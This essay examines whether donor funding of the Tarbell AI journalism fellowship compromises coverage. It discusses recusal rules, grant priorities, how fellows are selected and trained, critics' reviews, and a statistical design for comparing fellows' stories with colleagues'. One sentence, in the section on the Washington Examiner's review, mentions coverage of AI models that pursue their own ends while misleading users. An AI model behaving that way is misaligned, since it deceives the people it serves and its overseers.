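Tarbell can't claim to have no view about AI, because it publishes *Transformer*. It could still place reporters fairly if the people who write *Transformer*'s opinions had no part in selecting, teaching or renewing fellows. *Transformer*'s policy protects its own stories from Tarbell's donors but doesn't keep its staff out of the fellowship, so an editor should ask Tarbell whether another rule does. Moving *Transformer* into a separate organisation would be a cleaner solution, although both organisations would probably still depend on Coefficient.

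### When recusal is better

When a donor appears in a story, disclosure is usually enough. NBC's story was about OpenAI's treatment of several critics, only one of which was known to have given Tarbell money, and other reporters could check the facts. If NBC had kept the fellow off it, it would have lost a worthwhile story for little benefit. A rule requiring recusal whenever a donor appeared would also keep fellows from covering much of AI policy, because groups like the Future of Life Institute campaign on so much of it.

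Recusal is better than disclosure when the donor is the main subject and the reporter has to judge it. A fellow shouldn't investigate Coefficient or write a profile of Moskovitz. Tarbell depends so heavily on Coefficient that no disclosure note would convince a sceptical reader that the fellow had felt free to write honestly.

Host newsrooms could adapt Transformer's rules for its own reporters. A reporter with a significant conflict, such as a spouse who works for an AI company, can't cover that company directly. They may still write about its competitors or the wider industry if the article discloses the conflict. Staff can't own AI-focused funds or shares in individual companies they cover, but they may own broad index funds. The disclosure rule covers only romantic and financial relationships, so a reporter needn't mention a friendship. This leaves a sizeable gap, because donors, researchers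 and journalists in this field often know one another.

Such a rule, if applied strictly to Tarbell's donors, would bar fellows from covering Anthropic at all, because people who invested in the company supply most of the money. That would go too far, because a reporter can't cover AI properly while ignoring one of its leading companies. A fellow could report on Anthropic's models or safety record with a disclosure. Stories about its IPO, its share price or who got rich from it should go to someone else, because they are partly about the donors' gains.

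If the fellow is the only person on the desk who understands AI, recusing them from a story about Coefficient may mean that nobody writes it. Coefficient would then escape scrutiny because it had paid for the reporter. Tani met a milder form of this problem when he asked a leading thinker on media ethics in nonprofits about the Tarbell arrangement. The expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved, which was the right decision but left Semafor's readers without an independent opinion. Before the fellow arrives, a host should therefore choose a second reporter for stories about Tarbell's donors, and pay that reporter itself.

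## Whether the money affects what gets covered

The critics' stronger claim is that donors can influence coverage without intervening in any story. If their money pays for reporting on a subject, and an organisation they fund picks and trains the reporter, honest journalists will produce the coverage they want without being asked. The Washington Examiner made a version of this argument when it described donors paying to insert reporters who then amplify their concerns. The claim is hard to refute because it fits fellows who never hear from a donor as well as those who do. But the effects of subject, selection and training can be tested separately.

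### Paying for the subject

Money for AI journalism is meant to produce more AI journalism, so it is certain to have some effect on coverage. The size of that effect depends on how many reporters were already on the beat. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, which a Tarbell employee posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2025, cites an estimate by Shakeel Hashim, *Transformer*'s editor, that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time, not counting Tarbell fellows. If he was right, the 16 fellows of 2025 were 44% of full-time AI journalists. His figure is probably too low, and Tarbell raises money by arguing that the field is neglected. But even if there were 200 other full-time AI journalists, the fellows would still have been about 7% of the total.

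In a review collected by Manifund, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, said he was happy for Tarbell to have more money. But he doubted that AI journalism needed much more investment, because he never had trouble finding tech reporting to write about.

The priorities of the $10 million grants programme of October 2026 make some stories easier to fund than others, though they don't determine what reporters will find. Besides the priorities described earlier, Roush lists AI policy in the United States, Britain and the European Union, explanatory journalism, AI's "transformative potential" and its effect on labour markets. A proposal to investigate lobbying clearly fits the list, but a health desk that wanted to test whether AI reads scans as well as radiologists do would have to argue that its story fits under "transformative potential".

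The first two grants, to NPR's Power and Influence team and to *Machine Gods*, total $730,000. *Machine Gods* is due to run twice a week, so if its $480,000 covers a year, Tarbell is paying about $4,600 an episode. The grant would then fund about a hundred episodes on AI, even if Tarbell never suggests a guest or a question. NPR's $250,000 would pay two reporters for a year at the top of the ordinary fellowship scale. If NPR uses it to hire people it couldn't otherwise afford, it can report more on AI without reducing its coverage of other subjects. If NPR moves existing reporters to AI instead, some other stories will go uncovered, and listeners can't tell which ones.

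The choice of subject can also determine part of the conclusion. The series for which WNET returned the Arnold Foundation's money is an example. According to CJR, it was about public employees' retirement benefits, was called "Pension Peril" and had a $3.5 million grant that PBS failed to disclose. John Arnold, who made his fortune in hedge funds, had been involved in efforts to change pension policy. Even if his foundation never saw a script, it had paid for a series whose title implied there was a crisis.

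The gift that caused NBC's disclosure problem has a milder form of this defect. Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) describes the $150,000 as support for reporting on "current & future harms from AI". The money was for Tarbell's small reporting grants, not fellows' salaries, and equalled 43% of the $350,000 Tarbell planned to distribute through them in 2025. A journalist could use such a grant to show that a feared harm was exaggerated, but would struggle to justify a story about a benefit of AI.

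The wording of Tarbell's own grant calls has become more neutral. *Tarbell Center opens grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2025) summarises a call for work on subjects including leading AI companies and "potential harms". *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists six focus areas for the next summer's call, including AI in government and AI's effects on labour, and none mentions harm. The fellowship rests only on the assumption that AI deserves a full-time reporter. That is a weaker assumption than any of these grants rests on, and most editors already share it.

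### Choosing the reporters

Good work by the fellows doesn't show that Tarbell keeps its promise to ignore ideology when choosing them, because Tarbell has enough applicants to select for both quality and ideology. A recent Tarbell job advertisement mentioned vetting more than 2,000 applications, and Tarbell planned to take 20 fellows in 2026. If only one applicant in ten worried about human extinction from AI, Tarbell would still have about 200 such applicants and could fill all 20 places with good journalists who shared that worry.

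Tarbell recruits on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it at first asked for people concerned about AI's risks. Its profile there lists its interests as AI safety, AI governance, AI alignment, journalism and public communication on AI safety. Both are reasons to wonder whether the money affects what gets covered. But Tarbell recruits elsewhere too. SABEW's *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellow*, a listing by an association of business journalists, advertised the same fellowship to reporters who wanted to understand AI's technical and ethical sides, and didn't ask for any view about risk. The forum is also a sensible place to look for people who already know the subject.

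Tarbell could address much of the suspicion by publishing how many applicants and fellows came from each source. If the forum supplied a fifth of the applicants but three-fifths of the fellows, an editor would want to know why its applicants were selected at a higher rate.

Tarbell's staff are open about their own beliefs. In October 2025 its operations director, Sawyer Bernath, in *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, told forum readers that he thinks AI might cause human extinction and plans his career around that belief. Crosson had asked him to write the post but hadn't reviewed it. Bernath also insisted that Tarbell is "not an advocacy org" and often funds reporting its staff disagree with, for reasons he spelled out:

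- Tarbell is probably wrong about some things, and wouldn't find out if it supported only people who agreed with it.
- If it filled newsrooms with reporters convinced of extinction risk, people would accuse it of manipulating the press, "and they'd be right".
- Journalists and editors have much more appetite for ordinary AI stories, and it is hard to say in advance which stories bear on extinction.

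A critic could fairly call the last two reasons tactical. They explain why Tarbell can't push its staff's views harder, and they would weaken if newsrooms became more interested in stories about extinction. Still, an organisation that thinks getting caught would ruin it has a practical reason to behave well, as long as outsiders can see enough to catch it. Editors may trust that more than a statement of principle.

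*The Case for Journalism on AI* is also open about wanting influence. Its author, writing in a personal capacity, argued that journalism can "helpfully steer AI development", citing a *Financial Times* essay about the race to build "god-like AI" that reportedly helped create the political will for Britain's AI taskforce. One failing of AI journalism, the author wrote, is that many outlets treat talk of human-level AI as marketing hype. When a reader objected that support for journalism shouldn't depend on such views, the author called this "really fair pushback" and agreed that sceptical coverage was legitimate.

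Someone with these views could judge applications fairly, just as editors with strong politics hire good reporters who vote the other way. But Tarbell says it selects for understanding, among other things, and staff who agree about the main dispute on the beat may mistake an applicant's agreement for understanding. Putting a sceptic of AI risk on the selection panel would guard against this better than another statement about ideology.

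### Teaching them

In its appeal on Manifund, Tarbell says that journalists' scepticism about transformative AI is largely due to a lack of deep engagement with the evidence. If Tarbell is right, its course should make fellows less sceptical. An outside researcher could check by asking each class how likely they think transformative AI is within 20 years, before the course starts in June and again when it ends in August.

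A shift in fellows' opinions wouldn't prove indoctrination, since a health reporter who studies epidemiology will also change some opinions, and should. The syllabus would help distinguish teaching from persuasion, especially if it showed whether fellows read the best sceptics' own writing or only summaries by people who disagree with them.

Training also continues after the summer. The job advertisement that Bernath included in his post lists "mentoring fellows through their placements" among the duties of a Tarbell programme associate. Tarbell's own staff, as well as outside journalists, could therefore let mentoring turn into editorial direction. According to Manifund, 42% of those who had completed full-time fellowships by 2025 had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. They took what they had learned from Tarbell into these jobs, where there was no longer a placement to disclose.

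### What the Washington Examiner found

The most direct attempt to test the critics' claim is the Washington Examiner's November 2025 review of articles by that year's fellows. The Examiner found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics, and that many stories covered chatbots and self-harm, risks to sensitive data, deepfakes, misinformation, cheating, bias and the energy used by data centres. It said that only a "handful" of articles discussed positive uses of AI, and that the reporters who wrote them often wrote negative pieces as well.

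The review didn't report how many articles it covered, what share fell under each topic or its criteria for calling a story negative. It also had no comparison group. Deepfakes, cheating and data-centre energy use are common topics in AI coverage, so a review of almost any technology desk in 2025 would have found them. Of the topics this review listed, the most specific to the donors' worries was AI models that pursue their own ends while misleading users.

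The gloomy tone may have another explanation. The review itself noted that negative headlines attract far more attention than positive ones, which gives every newsroom a reason to run them, whoever pays the reporter. Its example of the fellow at the *South China Morning Post* is also less damning than it sounds. The fellow reported that AI had made a Chinese technology firm's research more efficient and, a few days later, covered a study suggesting that flattering chatbots could harm mental health, which is a normal mix of stories for a technology reporter.

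The Washington Examiner is a conservative outlet that has published other critical reports on groups linked to effective altruism. Tani noted that its review appeared around the time Semafor began asking about Tarbell. None of this makes the review's findings wrong, but they needed counts that readers could check.

The paper's second article, by Crozier in September 2026, was about who backs the groups that warn about AI. The article could establish a motive, but showing an effect on coverage requires comparing stories.

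### What the people involved say

The people at host newsrooms who said their own editors were in control know who assigns a story, but they can't easily see how selection and training shaped the ideas fellows bring to them.

Tani found that some of the fellows' work was favourable to AI and some was critical of OpenAI and Anthropic, but he gave no counts either. Criticism of Anthropic is good evidence that fellows aren't protecting the donors' investments. It is weak evidence that the donors' beliefs don't influence coverage, since people who fear advanced AI have reasons to criticise every company building it. The stories favourable to AI are better evidence of that.

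Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who is both a source and a donor, gave more specific praise. He wrote on Manifund that fellows who interviewed him had read the relevant paper, and that their articles usually contained far fewer factual errors than he was used to. But a reporter can get every fact right and still slant coverage by writing many stories about dangerous AI models and none about dangers that failed to appear.

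Dick Tofel, the former president of ProPublica, told a group of journalists that philanthropic funding is no different from advertising in its "bias or inherent corruption" (quoted in Cattel, 2026, *Dick Tofel on Protecting Editorial Independence in Nonprofit Journalism*). He argued that the rules professional newsrooms developed for dealing with advertisers adapt easily to donors. Tofel knows the subject well and has a stake in it, since ProPublica raised more than $225 million beyond its founding gifts under his leadership, and he now runs an advisory firm and sits on the boards of several journalism ventures.

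His comparison of donors to advertisers works for a donor who wants a story killed, because editors have long experience of refusing that request from car dealers. It is less reassuring about which subjects get covered. Newspapers built motoring and travel sections partly because advertisers would pay to appear in them, so advertising changed coverage even where nobody interfered with an article. Tarbell also recruits and trains its fellows, which car makers didn't do with motoring correspondents.

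Tani made the same comparison but drew a gloomier conclusion. He noted that media companies already take a cut of sales of products they recommend, and that independent writers sell ads to the industries they cover. He saw outside-funded reporters as a further loosening of the old boundaries. Tani isn't neutral, since Semafor competes with the host newsrooms. But he advised editors to hesitate out of concern for public trust, and that concern would apply even if the fellows' coverage were perfectly balanced.

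### Research on other funded journalism

Studies of other programmes suggest that funders commonly influence which subjects get covered. For *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed dozens of journalists, foundation staff and intermediaries involved in international nonprofit news. They found that foundations didn't try to dictate content, but that their funding encouraged longer stories on particular themes, outside the daily news agenda. That is close to what the critics say about Tarbell, though interviews can reveal only what people noticed and were willing to discuss.

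In *Best Practices in Funded Journalism and Trust in Local News Media*, Ha, Ali and colleagues studied Journalism Funding Partners, an intermediary that passes donations to mostly commercial local newspapers. They interviewed 11 funders and representatives of five news organisations, read the funding agreements and surveyed American adults. They describe a match between a funder's mission and the work it supports as a fundamental principle of the field. In 2022, for example, the intermediary funded ten climate reporters and planned to increase that to 15 to 20. One of its partners was the Energy Foundation, which promotes clean energy.

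The study recommends that agreements guarantee the newsroom editorial control. Such a clause protects a climate reporter's stories, but the paper still has a climate reporter because somebody offered to pay for one. The sample leans towards satisfied participants. Journalism Funding Partners, which published the study, supplied the contacts, and the McClatchy newspaper group chose one person to speak for four of the funded papers.

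### What a fair comparison would need

Neither study compared funded stories with unfunded ones, and nobody has published such a comparison for Tarbell. It wouldn't be difficult, because the stories are public. A researcher could collect 100 AI stories by fellows and 100 by colleagues on the same beat, at the same newsrooms and in the same months. Readers who couldn't see the bylines would mark each story that stressed risk, using a written definition, and the researcher would compare the two counts.

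The gap is 10 percentage points, but another sample of stories would give a somewhat different one. The usual measure of that uncertainty, the standard error, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.07, or 7 points.

The 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly −4 to 24 points. The result would be compatible with a large difference, or with fellows being slightly less focused on risk than their colleagues. With 400 stories in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 3 to 17 points, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

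Even that estimate is too optimistic, because the formula treats every story as independent. If 16 fellows each wrote 25 of the 400 stories, one fellow who specialises in AI accidents could account for 25 stories about risk. If stories by the same reporter are even modestly similar (a correlation of 0.1), the interval widens to about −3 to 23, nearly as wide as with the original 100 stories. More stories from the same fellows would narrow the interval only a little. A researcher would need several classes of fellows, so even a careful review of one year's output is unlikely to settle the matter.

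Even if a careful comparison found that fellows wrote more about AI's risks than other reporters did, it wouldn't show that Tarbell or a donor had interfered. The host newsroom may have taken a fellow because it wanted more reporting on AI safety, and assigned stories accordingly. Colleagues may have kept the earnings reports and product launches for themselves. People who apply to spend a year covering AI may also find its risks more interesting than other reporters do. Proving interference would require other evidence, such as a message about a draft or an editor's account of a dropped story.

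The researcher could narrow down the cause by also studying people who reached the newsroom interviews, didn't get a place, and went on to cover AI elsewhere, because Tarbell had approved them but never trained them. If their stories resembled the fellows', selection or self-selection would be the likelier explanation. If the stories were more like other reporters', the training or the host editors' assignments would be likelier. Only Tarbell and the hosts know who these people are, so the researcher would need help from one of them.
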